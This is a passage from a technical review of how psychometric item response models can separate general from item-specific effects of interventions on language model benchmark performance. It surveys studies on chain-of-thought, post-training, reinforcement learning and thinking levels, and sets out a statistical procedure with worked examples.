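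The method's weak point is its assumption of linearity. Fu and Green prove that an index becomes linear as items are added, but the proof assumes that each item's expected score is already a linear function of η. Logistic items don't meet that condition. Adding more of them removes noise, but the benchmark curve stays S-shaped. The indices in their simulations looked straighter with more items, probably because less noise and a wide spread of difficulties make the middle of the curve close to a line. Near a floor or ceiling, the linear method would bring back the spurious interactions that a logistic model is meant to remove.

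The linear method therefore suits experiments with many subjects and scores far from 0% and 100%, where the researcher wants to know the average effect. An item response model is better when scores are near those limits, or when the researcher wants to know which items changed. Fu and Green's objection hardly applies to one language model tested before and after an intervention, because there is no group of subjects across which the effect could vary. With many language models, a researcher can estimate a separate shift for each one, which is rarely possible with patients because each usually receives only one treatment.

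How researchers standardise the effect may matter more than how they weight the items. In *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, Gilbert compared scoring methods in simulations and on ten trial datasets. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation of noisy scores shrinks it by the square root of the scores' reliability, the share of their variance that isn't noise. With a reliability of 0.64, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations looks like 0.4. This shrinkage was larger than any difference the scoring weights made, and dividing the shrunken effect by the square root of the reliability corrects it.

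### Models that suit particular items

Language models can differ in ways that neither ability nor discrimination captures. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Their method places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

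logit(P) = θ − b − distance

A model does relatively well on items near it on the map. An intervention is general if it changes θ without moving the model on the map, and item-specific if it moves the model closer to some items and farther from others.

The map sorted many items by their correct answer. In one task with 250 yes-or-no questions, one model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while another did the opposite. Their scores were almost the same, at 49% and 51%. The first model would get this result by always answering "Yes" and the second by always answering "No", but the researchers couldn't confirm this because the records contain only whether each answer was right.

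Training can produce such differences. Luo and colleagues compare two versions of Mistral 7B that differ in their last stage of fine-tuning. On 250 items about humorous misspellings of names, the two got 109 and 113 right. But one beat the other by about 30 points when the correct option was A and trailed it by about 35 points when the correct option was C. A single ability can't explain a lead that reverses between groups of items. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

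They then gave each model its own bonus or penalty for each correct answer. Two models, one derived from Phi-3 and one from DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 correct answers in total but disagreed on 2,158 items. Removing the estimated answer effects moved the Phi-3 model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek-R1 model from 344th to 97th.

Another part of the study suggests that the new ranking should not be treated as the true one. The researchers tested 17 models on four benchmarks, scoring either the letters of the options or their full text. The letter-based ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on text alone before any correction, and 0.88 after the researchers removed the letter effects. An estimated answer effect can include real skill, for instance if the questions whose answer is "No" require different reasoning. In an intervention study, it is safer to report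 the effect separately for each correct answer, because a model that has only learned to answer "Yes" more often would gain on the questions whose answer is "Yes" and lose on those whose answer is "No".

### The same question in two languages

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used within-item contrasts to study the effect of asking a question in a local language instead of English. The study tested 79 language models in 13 languages and analyzed the results with a Rasch model, which gives each question one difficulty and each language model a separate ability for each language and type of question. Difficulty therefore cancels when a language model's results on the same question are compared across the two languages.

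Switching from English to the local language lowered performance by an average of 0.79 logits on questions that need no local knowledge, which the researchers interpreted as weaker command of the language. Results were mixed on questions about local culture. To separate knowledge from language skill, the researchers subtracted the effect of the switch on general questions from its effect on cultural ones. For Chinese, the switch lowered performance by 0.44 logits on general questions and raised it by 0.48 on cultural ones, so the estimated advantage for cultural knowledge was 0.92 logits. The advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

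The explanatory model can represent an intervention's effect as a common effect plus a deviation shared by a whole group of items. Estimating this shared deviation takes far less data than estimating a separate one for each item, and it separates the group-specific effect from the general effect, which the raw difference in accuracy can't do.

But a question's difficulty cancels out only if translation doesn't change it. Zhang and colleagues assume it doesn't, and they had native speakers check the translations of the cultural questions. Dhar and colleagues tested this assumption on other translated benchmarks and found differential item functioning in a large share of items. Shifts in both directions would partly average out, but the design makes a consistent shift likely, and that wouldn't average out. The general questions were originally in English, while the cultural questions were originally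 in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language results on the general questions and English results on the cultural ones. Both errors increase the estimated knowledge advantage. Including some general questions first written in the local language would show how much of the advantage comes from translation.

### A procedure for a base model and a treated model

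Comparing a base model with a treated version avoids the translation problem because both can answer the same questions. The procedure below tests whether a single shift explains the results.

Researchers can separate general effects from item-specific ones by running both versions of the model many times on every item, with the same prompts, settings and scoring rule. They should decide in advance which groups of items to compare, such as topics or answer formats. With only one attempt per version on each item, they can still compare groups, but they can't estimate how much the effect varies between individual items.

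Next, calculate each item's logit. If a version gets r of n attempts right, use

ln((r + ½) / (n − r + ½)).

The halves keep the result finite when r is 0 or n. The item's shift, dᵢ, is the treated version's logit minus the base version's. Its variance, vᵢ, is approximately 1/(r + ½) + 1/(n − r + ½), summed over the two versions. An item that goes from 20 correct answers out of 50 to 30 has a shift of 0.79 and a standard error of 0.40. An item with no correct answers in either set of 50 has a shift of 0 but a standard error of 2.0, so it is very little evidence that the intervention failed. If many items are like this, fitting the logistic model directly to the counts is more accurate.

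The common shift is the average of the item shifts, weighted by wᵢ = 1/vᵢ:

δ = Σwᵢdᵢ / Σwᵢ

To test whether the items vary more than chance would produce, calculate

Q = Σwᵢ(dᵢ − δ)².

If the true shift is the same for every item, Q should be close to the number of items minus one. Suppose there are 200 items, each estimated shift has a sampling variance of 0.16, and the observed shifts have a variance of 0.25. Q is then 311, whereas sampling error alone would give about 199, with a standard deviation of 20. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves 0.09, so τ is about 0.3 logits.

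For items near 50% accuracy, this design with 50 attempts per version has about an 80% chance of detecting a τ of 0.2. With ten attempts per version, τ has to be nearly 0.5 for the same chance of detection. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that an effect is general, and the researcher should report a confidence interval for τ as well as the p-value.

If Q is too large, the researcher can next check whether differences in item discrimination explain the spread, by taking each item's discrimination, aᵢ, from a calibration on untreated models, fitting dᵢ = aᵢδ and testing the spread that remains. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which compares models' answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, warns against skipping such an adjustment. It tests each item for changes between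 the languages but doesn't interpret them as conventional differential item functioning, because the tests don't adjust for an underlying trait.

The last step is to repeat the analysis with a second link. The table shows the effect of measuring a true one-logit shift with the probit link.

| Success before | Success after | Logit shift | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 4.7% | 1 | 0.43 |
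| 11.9% | 26.9% | 1 | 0.56 |
| 37.8% | 62.2% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 88.1% | 95.3% | 1 | 0.49 |
| 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 | 0.38 |

On the probit scale, the effect seems to be larger on items of medium difficulty. A pattern that varies this smoothly with the starting success rate, and disappears under another plausible link, is probably due to the curve. But if two items start at the same success rate and one improves much more than the other, no change of link can make their shifts equal. Plotting success after the intervention against success before it makes such differences easy to see. When all items share one curve shape and discrimination, a general shift puts them on a single rising line or curve, apart from noise, and the link affects only its shape.

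### A common shift can have another cause

Even if an intervention passes every step, it may not have raised ability. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) states the missing assumption that the treatment affects the observed data only through the latent outcome. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that a well-fitting model with one latent variable doesn't establish this, since a treatment could also act on each item directly. Their test can't prove the assumption, but it can reject it, as it did for a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later mortality.

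A change in answer format could produce a false pass. Suppose two thirds of a base model's failures on every item are answers that the scoring program can't read. Fine-tuning teaches the model the required format and nothing else. The unreadable answers to each item become readable, and they are right as often as the model's other readable answers to that item.

| Item | Right before | Wrong before | Unreadable before | Right after |
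|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Easy | 50% | 17% | 33% | 75% |

The odds of success triple on every item, so every item shifts by the same 1.10 logits and τ is zero. This shift does not reflect new knowledge, because the model's readable answers were already correct 25%, 50% and 75% of the time.

Other format problems can be detected because fixing them raises some items by more logits than others. If half the answers are unreadable regardless of the item, fixing the format doubles every success rate. An item that goes from 5% to 10% gains 0.75 logits, and one that goes from 45% to 90% gains 2.40. But if every item on a benchmark starts below 5%, all the gains would lie between 0.69 and 0.75 logits, and the result would again look like a general rise in ability.

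Researchers can check whether a gain comes from formatting by recording how often each version of the model gives a readable answer and by comparing accuracy among readable answers only. That comparison can mislead if the model tends to write unreadable answers to items it can't solve, so it helps to test both versions in a second format that the base model already handles well. A gain that came only from formatting should vanish there. If the same shift appears in both formats, formatting is an unlikely explanation, although the intervention may still have changed something else that affects every item, such as how long the model works before it answers.

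## Interventions on language models scored on an ability scale

Researchers have scored several interventions on language models in ability units, but mostly for whole benchmarks or groups of tasks. Studies that compare base and treated models item by item mostly report success rates instead. Even so, the results rule out a single shared shift in ability for some interventions.

### Forecasts from three components

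In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) forecast results on difficult tasks from scores on ordinary benchmarks. They collected scores for 77 base models (models with no training after pretraining) from 21 families, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that captured most of the variation between models. The first component, roughly a general average, explained nearly 80% of the variance. Adding a component for reasoning and one for programming brought this to about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

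They linked the components to accuracy on a target task with a logistic curve:

logit(P) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where P is the accuracy, the S values are a model's components, and the β values are weights fitted to the task. This resembles an item response model with three abilities. But the components are sums of raw accuracies, so they keep the floors and ceilings of the benchmarks behind them.

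To test the forecasts, the researchers fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Too many of the 47 models had nearly perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

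Accuracy followed smooth S-shaped curves on all four tasks. Curves fitted only to models that scored slightly above chance often predicted where accuracy would rise, and they predicted much better than fits based on compute. The forecasts, which the researchers published in May 2024, also held for models released later, such as Llama 3.1 405B. These results support the view that performance across tasks depends on a few shared abilities, one of them dominant. They don't yet show what an intervention does, because none of the models had received one.

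### Chain-of-thought is predictable but not uniform

Ruan and colleagues next compared three ways of answering GSM8K's mathematics problems: an ordinary prompt with example answers, a chain-of-thought prompt with eight worked solutions, and self-consistency, which samples five chain-of-thought answers and takes the most common one. They fitted a separate curve for each method to the weaker models' scores, and all three curves predicted the stronger models' scores well. Chain-of-thought's benefit grew much faster with capability than self-consistency's did.

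Subtracting the fit for ordinary prompting from the fit for chain-of-thought gives the effect in logits:

(β₁′ − β₁)S₁ + (β₂′ − β₂)S₂ + (β₃′ − β₃)S₃ + (α′ − α)

where the primes mark the chain-of-thought fit. If the weights had stayed the same, only α′ − α would remain, and every model would gain the same number of logits. But the weights changed. Under chain-of-thought, MMLU and the programming benchmark HumanEval counted for much more.

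For example, suppose the logit of accuracy is S₁ + S₂ − 3 with ordinary prompting and 2S₁ + S₂ − 3 with chain-of-thought, where S₁ is programming and S₂ is commonsense. Chain-of-thought then raises a model with S₁ = 2 and S₂ = 0 from 27% to 73% accuracy, but leaves a model with S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 2 at 27%. Someone who knows both components for each model can predict these different effects.

This is evidence for several abilities. The exact weights are less certain, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, which makes the benchmarks' contributions hard to separate. The differences between model families are also evidence for several abilities. Most families benefited similarly, but the Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, and the DeepSeek-Coder code models started to benefit at a lower level of capability and then gained more slowly. The study covered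 only prompting methods, so fine-tuning might behave differently.

An earlier study suggested that fine-tuning also affects some abilities more than others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Model size and instruction tuning related differently to each factor. The researchers inferred that a change that improves one ability might impair another, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after training.

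### Choosing training data with 50 questions per benchmark

A developer choosing between two collections of training text can train small models on each and forecast which will produce the better large model. Truong and colleagues tested whether ability estimates make this forecast possible with less compute. Their method, Beta-IRT, replaces each right-or-wrong score with the probability the model assigns to the correct option. It treats this probability as a draw from a beta distribution whose mean is the success probability in the usual logistic model. A precision parameter sets how tightly the observed probabilities cluster around that mean.

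In simulations with equal discriminations, Beta-IRT recovered item difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while right-or-wrong answers needed at least 64. The simulated probabilities had a standard error of only 0.01. Near 50%, that is a standard error of about 0.04 in the logit, so a single observation nearly determines the difference between ability and difficulty. Real probabilities fit the curve less closely, so the reduction in test-takers is probably smaller in practice.

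The main experiment used models trained on 25 mixtures of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues calibrated the items on models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark, fitted a line to ability against log compute, and extrapolated it to 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of the 190 pairs of mixtures in which the one forecast to score higher does so, and guessing would give 50%.

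The baseline was the usual two-step scaling law, which predicts loss from compute and then benchmark performance from loss. The researchers fitted it to both accuracy and the average probability of the right option. They plotted decision accuracy for each benchmark against the compute used for the fit, and did not give an overall percentage.

| Benchmarks | Beta-IRT's decision accuracy |
|---|---|
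| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | Level with the baseline fitted to answer probabilities |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No predictive trend |

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to items that are too alike in difficulty and discrimination to separate the models. Using 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks means using 500 out of 37,682, a reduction of 98.7% rather than the 99.9% given in their abstract. Calibration also still needs every question for the first five mixtures.

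Each mixture has its own line, θ = k log(compute) + c, so mixture A's lead over mixture B is

(k_A − k_B) log(compute) + (c_A − c_B).

If the slopes are equal, one mixture's lead in ability is the same at every scale, and if they differ, the lead grows or shrinks with scale. Decision accuracy depends only on which mixture leads at 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the lead is constant or changing.

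Abilities estimated from different benchmarks correlated strongly (0.99 for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), which supports one shared ability. But the models varied widely in size, and size alone would make most scores rise together. A stricter test would compare models of the same size and check whether a mixture that leads on one benchmark leads by the same amount on the others.

A smaller experiment with 12 models and 120 questions treated repeated attempts as the intervention. If a model solves a question with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

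1 − (1 − p)^k.

Ten attempts at a question raise a 5% chance of success to 40%, a gain of 2.5 logits, and a 50% chance to 99.9%, a gain of 6.9. The effect therefore looks item-specific on the logit scale. On the complementary log-log scale, the logarithm of −ln(1 − P), k attempts shift every item by the same amount, ln k. Repeated attempts don't raise the model's ability to solve a question in one try, and the logistic curve isn't the natural one for them. With 50 attempts per question, Truong and colleagues' method estimated success rates over repeated attempts more accurately than the standard calculation for nearly every combination of model and benchmark.

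### The limits of post-training

Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on instructions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high it can raise the scores of a model pretrained with a given amount of compute. They used several thousand models' scores on six benchmarks and modeled the 98th percentile of post-trained scores as an S-shaped function of log pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated 98th percentile was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

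To see whether the limits drifted, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. If a limit was stable, about 98% of the later models should fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more later models than expected exceeded the limit.

Floors and ceilings could explain part of this contrast, so it helps to convert the scores to logits. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are gains of 6.2 and 1.8 logits. Allowing for 10% guessing on MMLU-Pro raises its gain to 2.7 logits, still less than half the gain on MATH. A single ability shift could produce both gains only if MATH's benchmark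 curve were more than twice as steep as MMLU-Pro's.

Other results also support modeling several abilities rather than one. Pretrained models were already close to the post-trained limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the benchmarks to three components, only the first rose clearly with compute. However, none of these results come from comparing the same model with and without an intervention. Later models also had different pretraining data, so the drift reflects general progress, not just the effect of post-training.

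One analysis tests for a benchmark-specific effect on the logit scale. If answers to the AIME 2025 mathematics competition had leaked into training data, models released after the competition should score higher on it than their results on other mathematics problems predict. The researchers regressed the logit of each model's AIME score on the logit of its MATH-500 score and added a term for release after the competition. The term was positive but not significant (p = 0.15, 90 models), so a modest leak remains possible.

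### Longer thinking in ability units

Many current models let the user set how much they reason before answering. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) scored each combination of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker. It calibrated a two-parameter item response model on 53 such combinations and 820 new problems. Five language models judged the answers. Because the problems were private until then, leaked answers can't explain the gains.

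Raising the thinking level from low to high added 0.92 units of ability for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. The leaderboard spans about three units, so this setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The benefit nearly disappeared at the top, where the highest level added only 0.012 units for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Patel and colleagues also estimated the gain separately for each category of problem, averaged over models.

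| Category | Low to medium | Medium to high | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Each step improved performance in all three categories, and the total gains differ moderately between categories, by a factor of about 1.5. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to a single shared shift. However, the item calibration included the treated models, which can make a narrow effect look more general.

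A gain of 0.92 also doesn't mean that the odds of success rose by a fixed factor, because the units aren't ordinary logits of success. Patel and colleagues average a model's scores on a problem over five attempts, squeeze the average to between 0.001 and 0.999, and take the logit of the result. On a problem scored right or wrong, going from two correct attempts to three then counts as 0.8 logits, while going from four to five counts as 5.5.

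The method also treats empty or cut-off answers from failed runs as missing instead of wrong. This is reasonable when a server crashes, but it makes long thinking look better than it is when a model runs out of time because it can't solve the problem. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, 2.3% of runs failed, which was enough to lower its raw average below that of the next setting down.

### Two planning abilities

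In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also treated each combination of model and condition as a test-taker. They gave 11 open models 1,040 planning problems of eight types. The models answered directly, with chain-of-thought, or with a scratchpad program that let them keep notes in files.

The researchers compared item response models with one to four abilities. The version they preferred has two, and success requires both:

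P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

A model with a 90% chance on the first factor and a 10% chance on the second succeeds only 9% of the time, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The second, structural enumeration, covers which situations a series of actions could lead to.

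They then regressed the estimated abilities on model size and condition.

| Change | Operational reasoning (logits) | Structural enumeration (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain-of-thought instead of direct answers | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of direct answers | +1.97 | −1.19 |

A single ability shift could not produce this pattern. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 48% of the time, with factors of 50% and 95% on the first and 95% and 50% on the second. The average chain-of-thought effect would raise its success rate to 80% on the first problem and lower it to 40% on the second.

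The held-out answers are good evidence that one Rasch ability isn't enough. Their average loss fell from 0.357 with one ability to 0.325 with two, though only to 0.353 when the two abilities could compensate for each other. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each parameter by the logarithm of the sample size, gives much weaker support. The published values imply a sample size of 9, but with a sample size of 30, roughly the number of test-takers, the criterion would favor one ability. However, it probably penalises the two-ability model too heavily, because priors restrain many of that model's parameters, so the held-out answers are the better guide.

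The better fit also has another possible explanation. If the second ability barely differs between language models, its factor is nearly constant for each problem and acts as a ceiling on success. A statistical model with one ability and a separate ceiling for each problem might then fit about as well, but the comparison didn't include such a model.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two abilities by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of reachable situations. This raised estimated structural ability by 0.22 to 0.80 logits, with no clear change in operational reasoning. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text had no effect, and a false list lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, so the content of the list mattered. But the gain came mainly on questions about reachable facts, where accuracy rose from 57% with chain-of-thought to 70% with the list. On another structural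 task, identifying facts that every valid plan must pass through, accuracy went from 54% to 52%. The list may therefore have supplied part of the answer to one type of question without raising general structural ability.

The researchers found another sign of a distinct ability in the effect of answer format. Yes-or-no questions raised accuracy most on the tasks that required the most structural enumeration. The order stays almost the same after removing the guessing floor and converting to logits, with differences from −0.1 on checking a plan to 2.4 on finding unreachable actions. So the pattern isn't just a product of the percentage scale, where guessing could cause it by lifting every yes-or-no score towards 50%. The study as a whole supports the view that there are several abilities.

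### Changes on individual problems

Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model when its final answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped the problems in a 500-problem MATH test set by how often the base model solved them in 256 attempts. After training, the success rate rose substantially on problems where it had started moderately high, but hardly at all where it had started near zero.

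A uniform shift of 1.5 logits would also make the intervention look as if it works only on problems the model can nearly solve, because it would raise a 60% success rate to 87% but a 0.2% rate to only 0.9%. Averages within groups can't show whether problems with the same starting rate improved by different amounts.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) makes that comparison with 18 post-training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The main analysis covered competition problems that the base model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. Each trained model attempted every problem 64 times.

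If the shift were uniform, the gains in this range would follow the order of starting success rates almost exactly. For example, a shift of two logits adds 2 percentage points to a problem solved once in 256 attempts and 35 points to one solved 25 times. The rank correlations between starting rate and average gain were only 0.19 and 0.29 for the two base models. Sampling noise would weaken the correlation somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain values this low.

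The pattern was also consistent across runs. Duan split the runs into halves, correlated their average gains, and used the result to calculate how well a perfect predictor could match the average of independent runs. That correlation was about 0.9 for both base models. It fell only to 0.80 and 0.84 when the halves used separate estimates of the starting rate, which prevented them from sharing errors in that estimate.

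On the 152 problems that Duan could compare, gains on the two base models correlated at just 0.25. If unequal discrimination explained why some problems gained more than others, the same problems should have improved on both models, because discrimination is a property of the problem. The low correlation is strong evidence of item-specific change that depends on the base model, although it comes from success rates rather than a fitted item response model.

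The shared pattern explained 28% of the variation in a single run's gains on one base model and 36% on the other. Sampling noise explained 5% and 7%, and most of the rest was specific to the run. Even so, gains from one existing checkpoint predicted a new run's gains (correlations of 0.52 and 0.34) better than all the measures available before training put together (0.33 and 0.17).

Training can also make some problems harder. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. During reinforcement learning, some problems became solvable and others stopped being solvable, and the total could fall. A single rise in ability can't make a problem harder. Some of the losses will be due to chance, though, since a model with a 0.5% success rate fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time.

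Some gains come from finishing answers more often, which, like a formatting fix, can look like a general gain in ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the improvement from reinforcement learning into finishing within the length limit, solving problems more reliably, and, in rare cases, solving problems that the base model never solved. Similarly, Duan found that one of the two base models often ended without a final answer, and excluded the worst-affected problems from the main analysis.

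Fine-tuning on a narrow subject most clearly violates the assumption of a single shift. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with a version fine-tuned on tasks from a US health survey.

| Test | Before | After | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | 21.7% | 63.1% | +1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.4% | 22.0% | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.0% | 6.6% | −3.5 |

These changes are far too large to be noise, and no order-preserving rescaling can give them the same sign. The benchmark totals can't show whether the model lost mathematical ability or only stopped answering in the required form. The totals are consistent with either several abilities or item-specific effects.

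Losses can be more uniform than this. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested whether Gemma 4 31B preferred the grammatical sentence in each of 121,305 pairs, before and after post-training. After post-training, 14.5% of the items had changed from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. The newly wrong items were mostly ones where the base model had only weakly preferred the grammatical sentence, as expected from a downward shift shared by all items. But such a shift wouldn't correct wrong answers, so the roughly 3,500 corrections must come from noise or item-specific changes.

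### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared matched base and treated language models by estimating both a common shift and each item's deviation from it. *GIM* uses an ability scale but doesn't estimate a deviation for each item. Duan's study has repeated attempts by matched models but no ability scale.

Duan's design could support the paired procedure for separating general from item-specific effects. For a problem whose success rate rises from 2% to 10%, 256 attempts before training and 64 after it measure the shift with a standard error of about 0.6 logits. At that precision, the 249 problems in the analysis of the second base model would be enough to detect item effects with a standard deviation of about 0.3 logits. Testing whether the shift stays the same across the range of difficulty would require adding easier problems, because the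 sample contains only rarely solved ones.
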